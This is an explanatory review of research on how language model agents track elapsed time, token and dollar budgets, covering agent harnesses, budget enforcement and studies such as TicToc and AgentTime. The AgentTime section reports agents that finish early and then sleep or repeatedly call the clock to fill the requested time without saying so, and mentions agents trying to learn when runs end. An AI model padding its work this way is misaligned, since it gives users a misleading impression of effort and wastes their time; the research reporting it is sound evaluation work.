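# How language model agents reason about deadlines, clocks and spending limits

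## What an agent can know about its time and budget

A language model agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading the results and continuing until it decides to stop or something stops it. Such agents write software, search the web and operate computers, and a single run can last from under a minute to several days. Every run costs money, and users often want the result by a certain time. An agent could plan around both limits if it knew how much time and budget it had used and how much remained. Its knowledge of them depends on the text the model receives, and by default very little of that text concerns time.

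### The loop and the software around it

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers usually charge by the token. Everything else an agent does comes from the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and controls what information the model receives. In its glossary for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

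OpenAI's equivalent is Codex, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

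Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a user asking an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures, and then requests the two relevant files. Next it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. It then writes a sentence to the user, and the loop ends. The model was active four times and computed nothing in between.

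Each round adds to the prompt, bringing it closer to the limit of the context window, which is the maximum text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the rest. When a long run nears the limit, the harness can compact it by replacing the earlier conversation with a much shorter version.

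An agent can also start subagents, which each work on part of the task in their own context window. In Claude Code, a subagent returns a summary to the lead agent. Unless the harness adds the duration, those few paragraphs don't show whether the subagent worked for one minute or fifty.

### Why a model has no clock

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that a model has no access to its own speed or to the time that has passed since it began a response, although its training text contains a great deal about how long tasks take people and a harness can give it the current time. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds over a network connection to a provider and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card, with nothing in the prompt to show which setup is in use.

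Time spent waiting leaves even less trace in a model's input. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's existence into an active state, in which it processes input and generates text, and a standby state, in which it does neither. A user may spend ten minutes writing one sentence or paste in four pages in a second, but the model receives only the words. Similarly, when the model requests a command, the machine runs it and the output appears directly after the request in the model's input. The text can be identical whether the command took four milliseconds or four hours.

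*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) uses the term "temporal blindness" for agents' default tendency to act as if no time had passed between messages. An agent may therefore rely on a share price it fetched an hour ago. It may also make the opposite mistake and look up a fixed value, such as the radius of the Earth, twice.

The amount of text an agent writes can be a poor guide to how much time has passed. Wang and colleagues calculate wall-clock time, meaning time as an outside clock measures it, by multiplying the number of tokens by the seconds each token takes. An agent that writes 6,000 tokens takes 100 seconds at 60 tokens a second and 30 seconds at 200. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, report about 80 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.1, a recent Anthropic model, which would make it 75 seconds. If the agent then runs a test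 suite that takes four minutes, it spends longer waiting for the tests than writing at any of these speeds.

The run takes 340 seconds on the slower hardware and 270 seconds on the faster, so more than tripling the model's speed shortens the run by only about a fifth. An agent that knew its speed exactly but judged elapsed time from the length of its own text would estimate 100 seconds on the slower hardware when 340 had passed, which is too low by a factor of 3.4. On the faster hardware it would estimate 30 seconds when 270 had passed, which is too low by a factor of nine. Faster generation makes text a worse guide to time because waits then fill more of the run. This is also why Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Timely Machine*, measure the effort of tool-using agents in wall-clock time rather than in the length of the text they generate, which is the measure researchers had usually used.

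### How time information reaches a model

The most direct way for an agent to learn the time is to check a clock. An agent with access to a command line can get the time from the computer, and some harnesses provide a dedicated tool. *Time-Aware Agents* (2026), a technical blog post, describes both a callable clock and optional reminders of the current time in the June 2026 release of Codex's command-line version. A callable clock helps only if the model calls it. A single reading gives only the time of day, so to find out how long it has been working, the agent must subtract an earlier reading from a later one.

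Agents often receive timestamps without asking for them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found time cues in every transcript they examined, such as the number of seconds a test program took, the modification dates in a file listing, or the time on each line of a build log. An agent can compare an early file listing with a late one to work out roughly how long it has been working. In the example above, the agent's context shows that testing took four minutes if the test program prints its running time, but not if it prints only that the tests passed. The transcripts also contained the model's own earlier remarks about how long a step should take. These are less dependable because they are guesses, but they stay in the context alongside the measurements.

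A running countdown in the model's input shows how much time or budget remains, so the agent doesn't have to ask or do the subtraction itself. Anthropic offers developers a token countdown, which its servers update even while the model is writing. But a countdown tracks only the unit it counts, so a token countdown hardly changes during a four-minute test run.

Often the agent gets much less information than this. For example, a user writes "take half an hour" at the start and never mentions time again. The agent then has a target but isn't told how much time has passed, so it has to work that out another way.

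The agent's remaining option is to infer elapsed time from text alone. Wang and colleagues' Token-Time Hypothesis is that models do this by treating tokens as units of time and using the length and order of the text. The arithmetic above shows one weakness of this inference, and compaction adds another. Once the harness has replaced 100,000 tokens of work with a 2,000-token summary, the length of the context no longer reflects how much the agent has done.

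Giving an agent information about its time and budget does not determine how the agent will use it. When Cheng and colleagues put a timestamp on every message in a conversation, the agents' decisions about whether to fetch fresh information still often differed from those people preferred.

### Units of budget, and what enforces them

Users and developers limit agents mainly in seconds, tokens, tool calls and money. These units have no fixed conversion rates between them.

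| What happens | Seconds | Tokens | Tool calls | Model charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes 6,000 tokens at 60 a second | 100 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 tokens of output |
| A test suite runs and prints ten lines | 240 | about 200 | 1 | almost nothing |
| The agent reads a long file | about 1 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 tokens of input |
| Four subagents write 6,000 tokens each, side by side | 100 | 24,000 | 4, to start them | four times the first row |

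An agent can be well within one limit and far over another. This is clearest with subagents, since a lead agent that is short of time can use them to finish sooner but will use more tokens. Docker documents a harness that lets a developer set separate limits on cost, tokens and time, such as 100,000 tokens and ten minutes, and stops the run when it exceeds any of them.

Even a limit in a single unit needs a rule for what counts. Anthropic's software kit for building agents can limit the number of rounds of tool use, and one round may include several calls. A limit of two rounds would have stopped the test-fixing agent after it had read the files but before it edited anything. Tokens are harder to count because the harness resends the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens. Over three requests,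 the model generates 5,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and receives tool results of 2,800 and 1,200 tokens. Together these use 19,000 tokens of the budget and leave 81,000. Resent text does not count against the budget again, but the provider still charges for it, at a rate that depends on whether it has cached the earlier computation.

Limits also differ in what happens when the agent reaches them. With an advisory budget, someone asks the model to respect a limit, but nothing enforces it. Anthropic describes its task budgets as "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and warns that the model may exceed them when stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing.

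The harness or the provider enforces a hard cap by cutting off or pausing a run that reaches it. One such cap limits the tokens a model may generate in a single request, and a response that reaches it breaks off. Anthropic's agent kit also lets a developer set a cap in dollars. Subagents' spending counts towards this cap, and once the total reaches it, the harness starts no more subagents and stops any still running in the background.

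A hard cap stops a run whether or not the model has any information about it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, for example, gave all runs of a task a hidden cutoff at twice the longest duration they requested for it. Developers can also give the agent an advisory figure to pace itself against and set a hard cap somewhat above it. If a hard cap stops an agent at exactly 100,000 tokens, the stopping point is no evidence about the agent, but if the agent finishes its report at 95,000 with only an advisory budget, its own choices may partly explain why it stopped there.

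### Three skills, and what it takes to internalise a budget

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko divide an agent's handling of time into three skills:

- Forecasting is predicting, before a task, how long it will take the agent.
- Retrospection is estimating, after a task, how long it took.
- Duration-following is working on a task for the length of time the user asked for.

An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. It may correctly forecast that a task will take ten minutes, and correctly report afterwards that it did, but still fail a user who asked it to keep improving the result for an hour. All three abilities also leave out the middle of the task, when the agent makes most of its decisions about spending. Budget awareness is the ability to estimate, during a task, how many more resources the task will need and whether the agent can still finish it.

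An agent can do well on any of these by following outside cues, such as a countdown, or by having internalised the budget. As a working definition, a model has internalised a budget if its estimates or choices stay accurate when someone removes the outside cues. Suppose two agents each have an advisory budget of 100,000 tokens and a countdown, and both finish their work at about 95,000. If the countdown is removed but the original instruction stays, the agent that has internalised the budget still finishes near 95,000. The other, which relied on the countdown, might run on to 160,000 or stop at 40,000 with the work half done.

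The same test applies to estimates of elapsed time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko showed models records of their own finished runs and asked how long each run had taken, first with timestamps and other time cues and then without them. A model that had relied on those cues should do much worse without them.

The definition must specify what counts as an outside cue. The agent must still be given the limit, or it has nothing to keep to. It also keeps access to its own text. For a token budget, that text and the tool results contain nearly everything the agent needs, at least until the harness compacts them. A model could in principle learn to judge how much it has written and read.

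Time is harder to internalise, because generation speed depends on the hardware and the provider. A model might learn that it takes about 100 seconds to generate 6,000 tokens, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of more than three if the provider moved it to faster machines. It might also learn from timestamped examples in its training data how long a test suite usually takes, and so allow four minutes for one without seeing a clock. That estimate would be useful for test suites in general but would fail for one that hangs for an hour.

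An agent that reads a countdown well is good enough for many users when a countdown is available, but often there isn't one. For example, Anthropic's token countdown is available to developers who build their own agents on its models but not inside Claude Code, so the same model may have a countdown in one setting and not in another.

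## Tests of whether models can tell how much time has passed

Studies of models' sense of time seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models have some awareness of time passing. Garikaparthi concluded in 2026 that models can't estimate how long their own work takes, and Cheng and colleagues found that agents mostly fail to account for the time between messages. Much of the conflict arises because the studies test different abilities. A model can work out that a 500-token answer took longer to write than a 50-token one without knowing whether the longer answer took five seconds or fifty. It can also read a timestamp correctly and still act on out-of-date information.

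### Judging time from text

To test their Token-Time Hypothesis, Wang and colleagues took 300 user prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, each with two answers of very different lengths. A model had to pick the answer that took longer to generate. The basic version specified that a single model had written both answers at the same constant speed. Other versions added token counts or timestamps. In some, the timestamps showed that the longer answer had taken less time, so the shorter answer was correct.

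The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%. The last two models had training in step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | No cue | Token counts | Timestamps that agree with length | Timestamps that contradict length | Contradictory timestamps plus token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
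| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

Without any cue, all six models did better than guessing, which is the main reason the study seems positive. But the prompt supplied most of the answer, because at a constant speed the longer text takes longer, and the model only has to compare two lengths. To estimate a duration, a model must also know how many seconds each token takes, and nobody asked the models for an answer in seconds. The scores therefore support the part of the hypothesis that links more text with more time, but they don't show whether a model knows the rate.

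The contradictory timestamps matter more for agents, whose input often includes both a long transcript and a clock reading. Token counts alone had raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy to nearly 100%. Adding them to contradictory timestamps lowered its accuracy to 49%, because the model often relied on the length of the text even when the timestamps contradicted it. The two reasoning models nearly always relied on the timestamps.

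These scores are out of date, since all six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and newer ones have replaced them. Wang and colleagues also tested no commercial models. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a later study of judging time from text, uses subtler material. It compares GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models with people on how time seems to pass in stories.

### Hurrying under time pressure

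Wang and colleagues also tested whether models shorten their answers when a user is short of time. They asked the same six models 2,017 questions on common sense, school mathematics and science, once without a plea for a fast answer and once with one. The pleas shortened answers by an average of 10.6% on common sense, 8.4% on mathematics and 5.5% on science. Accuracy on the easier common sense and mathematics questions changed by less than one percentage point for every model, and three models gained about three to four points on the science questions.

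Wang and colleagues call this shortening "temporal empathy", but concede that the models may simply have learned to associate "quick" with "brief". The size of the savings somewhat supports the simpler explanation. At 60 tokens a second, Qwen2.5-72B's 21% cut on common-sense questions would save the user 0.7 seconds. QwQ-32B's science answers were the longest in the experiment, and its 7.5% cut would reduce the wait from about 114 seconds to 106. A user in a hurry gains most from cuts to long answers, yet the science answers shrank by the smallest percentage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were balancing speed against difficulty, which is also possible. Testing a prompt that asked for a brief answer without mentioning time would have helped to separate these explanations.

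The third experiment, BombRush, is a game in which a model has 300 seconds to reach a hidden bomb on an eight-by-eight grid. Each turn, the model receives a map, the bomb's direction and distance, the seconds remaining and the seconds its last reasoning took. It replies with its reasoning and a move of one square. The harness simulates time by converting tokens into seconds at a rate set for each model, from 0.005 seconds per token for the wordy QwQ-32B to 0.166 for the terse Qwen2.5-72B. In a harder version, the bomb moves and the model must use a turn to locate it. A control version replaces the bomb with treasure and has no time limit.

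The four larger models each played 100 games of every version. In the bomb version, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per turn as time ran down, while their output in the treasure hunt stayed steady. This is the best evidence in the study that a model adapts during a task. But averaged over whole games, all four models wrote more per turn in the bomb version than in the treasure hunt. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 287 tokens per turn, compared with 238 in the treasure hunt, and QwQ-32B averaged 2,624, compared with 2,472. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the added difficulty.

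The time limit was also loose. With a stationary bomb, no model ran out of time in more than 6% of its games, and on average, successful games ended with more than half the time left. With a moving bomb, 10% to 30% of games ran out of time.

BombRush tests how a model responds to a limit it can see. The instructions warned that longer reasoning would use up time, and a countdown appeared every turn, but Qwen2.5-72B never mentioned that trade-off in its reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B mentioned it in only 9% of its turns in the harder game, compared with 51% for QwQ-32B. BombRush's clock advances with the tokens generated, which hides differences in hardware. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) includes a token-driven clock too, but adds one that follows the actual generation time and another that pauses while the model generates. Comparing results across the three clocks shows how much of a model's difficulty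 comes from slow generation.

### Knowing one's own speed

Garikaparthi removed the countdown and asked four models to forecast, in seconds, how long a task would take them. The 68 tasks included summaries, stories, logic puzzles and programs ranging from "hello world" to an engine for matching text patterns. Garikaparthi then ran each task and measured the time from the request to the end of the response.

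| Model | Median forecast, as a multiple of the actual time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 |

GPT-5 would typically forecast about a minute for a task that took ten seconds. The two small open models tended to forecast too little time, so Garikaparthi's main finding, that forecasts are four to seven times too high, holds only for the two OpenAI models.

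The OpenAI models' forecasts did rise with the actual times. The correlation was 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Garikaparthi suggests that these models had learned how the description of a task relates to the length of its answer. If so, they could roughly estimate how much text they would produce but not how fast they would produce it, which fits Wang and colleagues' findings.

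Comparisons between tasks support the same conclusion. When Garikaparthi paired tasks at random and asked which would take longer, the models were right almost every time, because the durations often differed by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi then built 26 pairs to make simple rules of thumb fail, and accuracy dropped to between 46% and 58%. In 11 of these pairs, the task labelled as harder was faster, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of the 11. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judged duration by apparent difficulty.

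That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In four of the 11 pairs, the measured times differed by less than a second, as with the pattern-matching engine (12.6 seconds) and a history question (13.1 seconds). The other three models scored about 50% on the 11 pairs. If all four models had been guessing independently, there would be about a one in eight chance of at least one doing as badly as GPT-5. The near-perfect scores on random pairs also matter, because an agent choosing which of two jobs to start first often needs no finer judgment.

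After models finished a task, Garikaparthi also asked them to estimate how long it had taken, in a prompt that repeated the task and the response. The estimates were still unreliable. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. OLMo3-7B's average estimate of 30 seconds was close to the actual 27, but its estimates didn't rise and fall with the actual times, so the match was probably luck.

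In six longer tasks, such as building a web page or repairing a small software project, the models had a command line and other tools. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, after forecasting 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o completed two. Its other four runs each lasted just over ten minutes, but afterwards it estimated that each had taken about 30 seconds or less. Its forecasts for those four had been much better, at 0.4 to 2 times the actual duration. GPT-4o had forecast minutes for nearly every task, and these runs did take minutes. Garikaparthi's summary that forecasts were off by a factor of five to ten therefore doesn't apply to these four runs.

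GPT-5's forecasts of how long its runs would take also became more accurate by accident when Garikaparthi had it reason more before answering. Its median forecast was 7.8 times too high at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times too high at the highest. The error shrank because more reasoning made the runs longer, which brought them closer to the forecasts.

Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have information about how long tasks take people but not about how fast they themselves run. This fits the OpenAI models, which forecast human-scale times for quick jobs. It fits the small models less well, since they tended to forecast too little time. No experiment compared the forecasts with the time people would need. Garikaparthi also calls the limitation architectural, meaning that it comes from how the models are built and that adding timestamps won't fix it.

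One small experiment suggests that missing information is at least part of the problem. GPT-5's forecasts of how long five tasks would take were on average 13.2 times too high. After Garikaparthi told it the size of its error on one of them, its forecasts for five new tasks averaged 2.3 times too high. The new tasks may have been easier to forecast, and some forecasts were still off by a factor of two to four. But feedback on one task may have removed much of the error, which would be hard to explain if models could not use timing information. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that newer coding agents also tend to overestimate how long tasks will take.

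### Acting on a timestamp

If the harness supplies the time, the agent no longer needs to know its own speed, but it still has to decide what the elapsed time means for the task. *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this called TicToc. The test had 34 scenarios at first and 76 in the final version of the paper, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*.

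Each TicToc conversation contains a tool result and ends with a question that the agent could answer from that result or by calling the tool again. The wording stays the same while the time gap before the last message changes. For fast-changing information, such as the orders on a stock exchange, the gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours. For slow-changing information, such as an airline's baggage policy, they average three minutes, three days and three months. The final version has 1,864 conversations, each with three gaps. Students and paid crowd workers judged whether the agent should answer directly or fetch new information, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

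They then compared the decisions of 18 models with these preferences, using a score on which guessing earns 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because nothing in the input showed how much time had passed. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Larger models improved slightly, but most models called tools more often overall, including when people preferred the earlier result.

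When Cheng and colleagues stated the elapsed time outright, most models did no better than with timestamps alone, and the rest gained at most four percentage points. Difficulty with subtraction therefore doesn't explain the low scores. The models often left time out of their reasoning. In the reasoning texts of six Qwen3 models, timestamps appeared less than 4% of the time, and general words such as "hour" or "date" appeared at most 16% of the time.

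Models also called tools more often in conversations with more turns. This remained true when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar gaps, either around three minutes or around three days. They suggest that models use the number of turns to judge how old a result is. If so, this is a harmful case of the Token-Time Hypothesis, in which models estimate elapsed time from the amount of text even when a timestamp is available.

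Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A general reminder to be aware of the elapsed time had little or no effect.
- Worked examples substantially improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. One explained that soil measured as wet five minutes ago needs no new check, while soil measured four days ago does.
- Training on people's preferences produced large gains in all five open models they trained, which had at most eight billion parameters. The method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

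Cheng and colleagues trained the models on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26, so the models had not simply memorised which services need frequent checks. At least in small models, the failure seems to come largely from how they had learned to use tools. The gains don't show that the models acquired an internal sense of time, because their input still included timestamps.

TicToc measures agents against human preference, which isn't always the best policy. An extra call might cost almost nothing in one system and a great deal in another, and the agents had no prices to weigh. The comparison was also somewhat uneven because the human judges had instructions to pay special attention to a label showing the elapsed time, while the models in the main test only had timestamps among the other text. But the reminder gave models a similar hint and barely helped, so this difference probably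 explains little of the gap.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent does take account of the date. In its conversations, written in Chinese, a user books something such as a medical check-up for 6 May. The user returns after the appointment, for example on 5 June, and asks how to plan the evening. The conversation doesn't show whether the user attended. A good answer suggests a normal evening or asks what the user has in mind, rather than telling the user to fast for tomorrow's check-up.

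The four models that showed their reasoning usually checked the clock when the question gave no date. Su and colleagues examined 346 answers that these models gave when they had the current date, from either the clock or the prompt. In 342, the reasoning included the fact that the appointment had passed, but 116 of those answers still treated it as upcoming. The error was no less common after a longer absence.

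Stating outright that the appointment date had passed cut such answers from 73 to none in 123 matched pairs of conversations. Stating the elapsed time barely helped in TicToc, probably because a model told that "three hours have passed" must still judge how quickly the information goes out of date, while "the appointment has passed" already includes that judgment. Even when told that the date had passed, the model used wording associated with a completed appointment in about half of its answers, sometimes with a hedge, although it had no record that the user had gone.

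Su and colleagues used invented conversations and always asked the same question, so their error rates may not apply to ordinary use. The models still differed widely, with two of the four giving 111 of the 116 contradictory answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 58 contradictory answers out of 87, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave none out of 84.

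## Coding agents asked to work for a set time

Most of the experiments so far used tasks that take a model seconds or a few minutes, and few ran a model inside the software people use for real work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's AgentTime, a benchmark from October 2026, runs coding agents in Claude Code and Codex and asks them to work for anywhere from about a minute to several days. It separately tests how well agents keep to a requested time, forecast how long a task will take, and estimate afterwards how long it took. The agent that did best at keeping to the requested time usually finished very close to it, but its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of almost three.

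### How the benchmark works

AgentTime has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. In 52 of them, the agent answers a hard exam question from its own knowledge. These come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. The other tasks need tools and include fixing software, editing slides, operating a desktop computer, reproducing published research and training a small language model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort.

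For the duration-following test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added one instruction to each task, setting how long the agent should work. Each agent did each task three times with three different requested durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. For an exam question, the requests were usually 75 seconds, 5 minutes and 20 minutes. A timer ran outside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent works, and the agent had a tool for checking a clock. A run counts as on time if it lasts between 95% and 105% of the requested duration, a margin of less than four seconds either way for a 75-second request.

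In their introduction, they also cite a report of agents trying to learn when their runs would end.

### How closely the agents kept to the time

Astra ended 63% of its runs on time, Sol 39% and Fable 4%. Differences in general ability can't explain gaps this large. On the 16 benchmarks with enough graded runs from all three agents, Astra averaged 62%, Sol 56% and Fable 55%, with overlapping margins of error.

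The share of runs on time doesn't show how far the other runs missed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use the geometric-mean deviation to measure this. They use the within-task slope to measure how strongly an agent responds to the requested time. The table shows how both are calculated for one task, a computer-aided design job from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

| Agent | Minutes used when asked for 5 | When asked for 20 | When asked for 80 | Deviation | Slope |
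|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 13.4 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0 | 20.3 | 80.8 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.2 | 20.6 | 80.8 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

A single run's deviation is the longer of the requested and actual times divided by the shorter. Fable's three runs have deviations of 2.68, 1.28 and 3.92. Their product is about 13.5, and the cube root of that is the geometric mean, so Fable's overall deviation is 2.4. A simple average of actual time divided by requested time would be 1.24, which looks much better only because the overlong first run partly cancels out the two short ones.

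The slope compares proportional changes. Between the first request and the last, the requested time grew by a factor of 16, but Fable's actual time grew by a factor of only 1.52. The slope is the logarithm of 1.52 divided by the logarithm of 16, or 0.15. The usual method, fitting a line through all three points, gives the same answer here because each request is four times the one before. A slope of 1 means the agent's working time grows in proportion to the request, and a slope of 0 means the request makes no difference. The slope is "within-task" because it compares runs of the same task, so an agent doesn't score higher merely for taking longer over bigger jobs.

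An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it always took twice the requested time, it would have a perfect slope of 1 but a deviation of 2. An agent that ignored the requested time and always stopped after 20 minutes on the design task would have a slope of 0 and a deviation of 2.5. Fable's deviation over the whole benchmark was 2.9, so it came no closer to the requested times than an agent that ignored them might. Astra's deviation was 1.18.

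Astra's misses were also concentrated in the shortest requests. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list individual times for the 98 Astra runs they used to compare harnesses. Astra was on time in 2 of 32 runs at the shortest requested time, 25 of 33 at the middle one and all 33 at the longest. On the 18 exam questions among these tasks, it missed every 75-second request, but typically by about nine seconds. Sixteen of those 18 runs would have counted as on time under an earlier, wider band of 80% to 125% of the requested time. For most users, then, 63% understates how well Astra keeps to a time.

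On the same tasks, Fable missed the requested time by ending 49 runs early and 44 late. It tended to overrun short requests and stop well before the end of long ones. It answered one science question in 92 seconds when asked to work for 75 seconds, and in 32 seconds when asked to work for 5 or 20 minutes.

Fable's late finishes were partly due to how it counted time. On hard questions, it did most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, then counted the requested time from that check. In one Codex run with a 75-second request, it thought about a chemistry question for ten minutes before checking the clock to "pace this against the 1.25-minute window you asked for". It answered 15 minutes into the run, almost five minutes after the check, so it overran even by its own count. Late counting also can't explain why Fable stopped early when it had plenty of time left.

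Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that duration-following comes from training that emphasises such instructions, but their experiments don't test this.

The results cover three agents from two companies and one wording of the instruction. A request phrased as a deadline or a minimum might produce different behaviour. Each agent ran each task only once at each requested duration, so individual results may partly reflect chance. Cost was a major constraint, since the project used about $93,000 of computing at list prices. Only four tasks included requests longer than 8.3 hours, so they provide little evidence about work lasting days.

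The models are also no longer the newest. Fable 5.1 and Astra date from the first days of September 2026 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026; Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the successor to Fable 5.1.

### Swapping the harnesses

Fable ran in Claude Code, unlike the other two agents, so the harness might have caused its poor results. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 exam questions and 16 tasks that need tools. They kept the prompts, clock tool and cutoffs the same. After they removed refusals and technical failures, each model had 98 runs to compare across the two harnesses.

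| Model and harness | Questions on time, of 54 | Deviation | Slope | Tool tasks on time, of 44 | Deviation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 1 | 3.51 | 0.03 | 4 | 2.73 | 0.13 |
| Fable 5.1, Codex | 1 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 0 | 3.06 | 0.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 35 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 25 | 1.16 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Code | 12 | 1.26 | 0.85 | 14 | 1.45 | 0.69 |

Codex improved the slope of both models, but Fable in Codex still responded to the requested time far less than Astra did in Claude Code. The paper attributes about 0.15 of the difference in slope to the harness and about 0.7 to the model. Sol's slopes in Codex were 0.78 and 0.62, clearly below Astra's in Codex, which also suggests that the model matters.

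The swapped runs also reached the models by a different route, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated 35 of Fable's question runs in Claude Code and changed only the route, Fable's deviation fell from 3.78 to 2.95. That drop is at least as large as the improvement on questions that Codex seemed to bring. Fable's slope changed by only 0.06, so they rely on slopes for this comparison.

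Using OpenRouter may also have made Astra late in some runs. Its steps in Claude Code took a median of 25 seconds by this route. At that speed, an agent asked to work for 75 seconds has time for about three steps, and one slow step is enough to make it late. An on-time rate therefore depends partly on how fast the provider runs the model that day.

An August 2026 forum post on *AgentTime*'s preliminary work, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, reported a larger effect from the harness. GPT models took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. According to the post, Claude Code kept going until the agent judged the task solved, while Codex often stopped at a certain time. In the October runs, the difference between harnesses varied by model. Fable took longer in Codex, by a median factor of 1.7, while Astra took only 7% longer in Claude Code. The two studies used different models,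 and the agents in the earlier one had no requested duration. A harness can change how long an agent works without making it better at following a requested duration.

Fable's longer runs in Codex did not improve its results. On the exam questions, it wrote about 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex as in Claude Code, but answered 43 of 54 correctly in Codex and 48 in Claude Code.

### Finishing on time without using the time

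An agent can run for the requested time by finishing the task early and then waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read transcripts to see what agents were doing as that time ran out. They counted an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was running.

Astra met the standard for working in 11 of the 49 on-time runs reviewed on tasks with tools. In another 24, it re-checked work it had already done. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then slept, meaning it ran a command that makes the computer wait. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 reviewed on-time runs. All four of Fable's on-time runs met the standard, but four runs are too few to support a comparison.

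The rate of sleeping depends heavily on which runs are counted. Those 14 runs are 29% of Astra's on-time runs with tools, but 9% of all 158 Astra runs with transcripts that could be classified, which include exam questions and runs that missed the requested time. The first figure is more relevant to a user who wants to know what an on-time finish means. Both figures count only sleeping, so they miss other kinds of waiting. In one 75-second run, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds and then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed. Re-checking can also fill time, though it sometimes finds errors.

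Whether sleeping is a failure depends on the task. If a user asks for an hour of work on a program that could always run faster, an agent that sleeps for half the hour has wasted the user's time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko think a quick reply to an exam question with a settled answer is usually better than using the full time. They argue that evaluations should also consider whether agents are open about how they spent the time. An agent that replied "I finished after ten minutes and found nothing else to improve" would miss the time target but give the user more useful information than one that slept for fifty minutes without saying so. They also caution that neither sleeping nor returning early is evidence that an agent is trying to evade monitoring.

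Asking agents to work longer usually did not change their scores. Depending on the agent, the score was the same at the longest and shortest requested times on 62% to 64% of tasks. Astra's runs were about 12 times as long at the longest requested time as at the shortest, but its score rose on only 23% of tasks and fell on about 13%.

Some of those increases were probably due to chance. Fable's score rose about as often as Astra's, although Fable barely extended its work. Judging by its slopes on the tasks in the harness comparison, asking Fable to work 16 times as long made its runs only 1.1 to 1.4 times as long. If more working time caused most of the improvements, Astra should have improved much more often than Fable.

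The choice of tasks also limits how much extra time can help. Many graders give only a pass or a fail, so an agent that passes when asked to work for the shortest time can't improve its score with more. Astra answered 96% of the GPQA questions correctly across its runs, which left it almost no room to improve. But extra time clearly helped on some tasks. In one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

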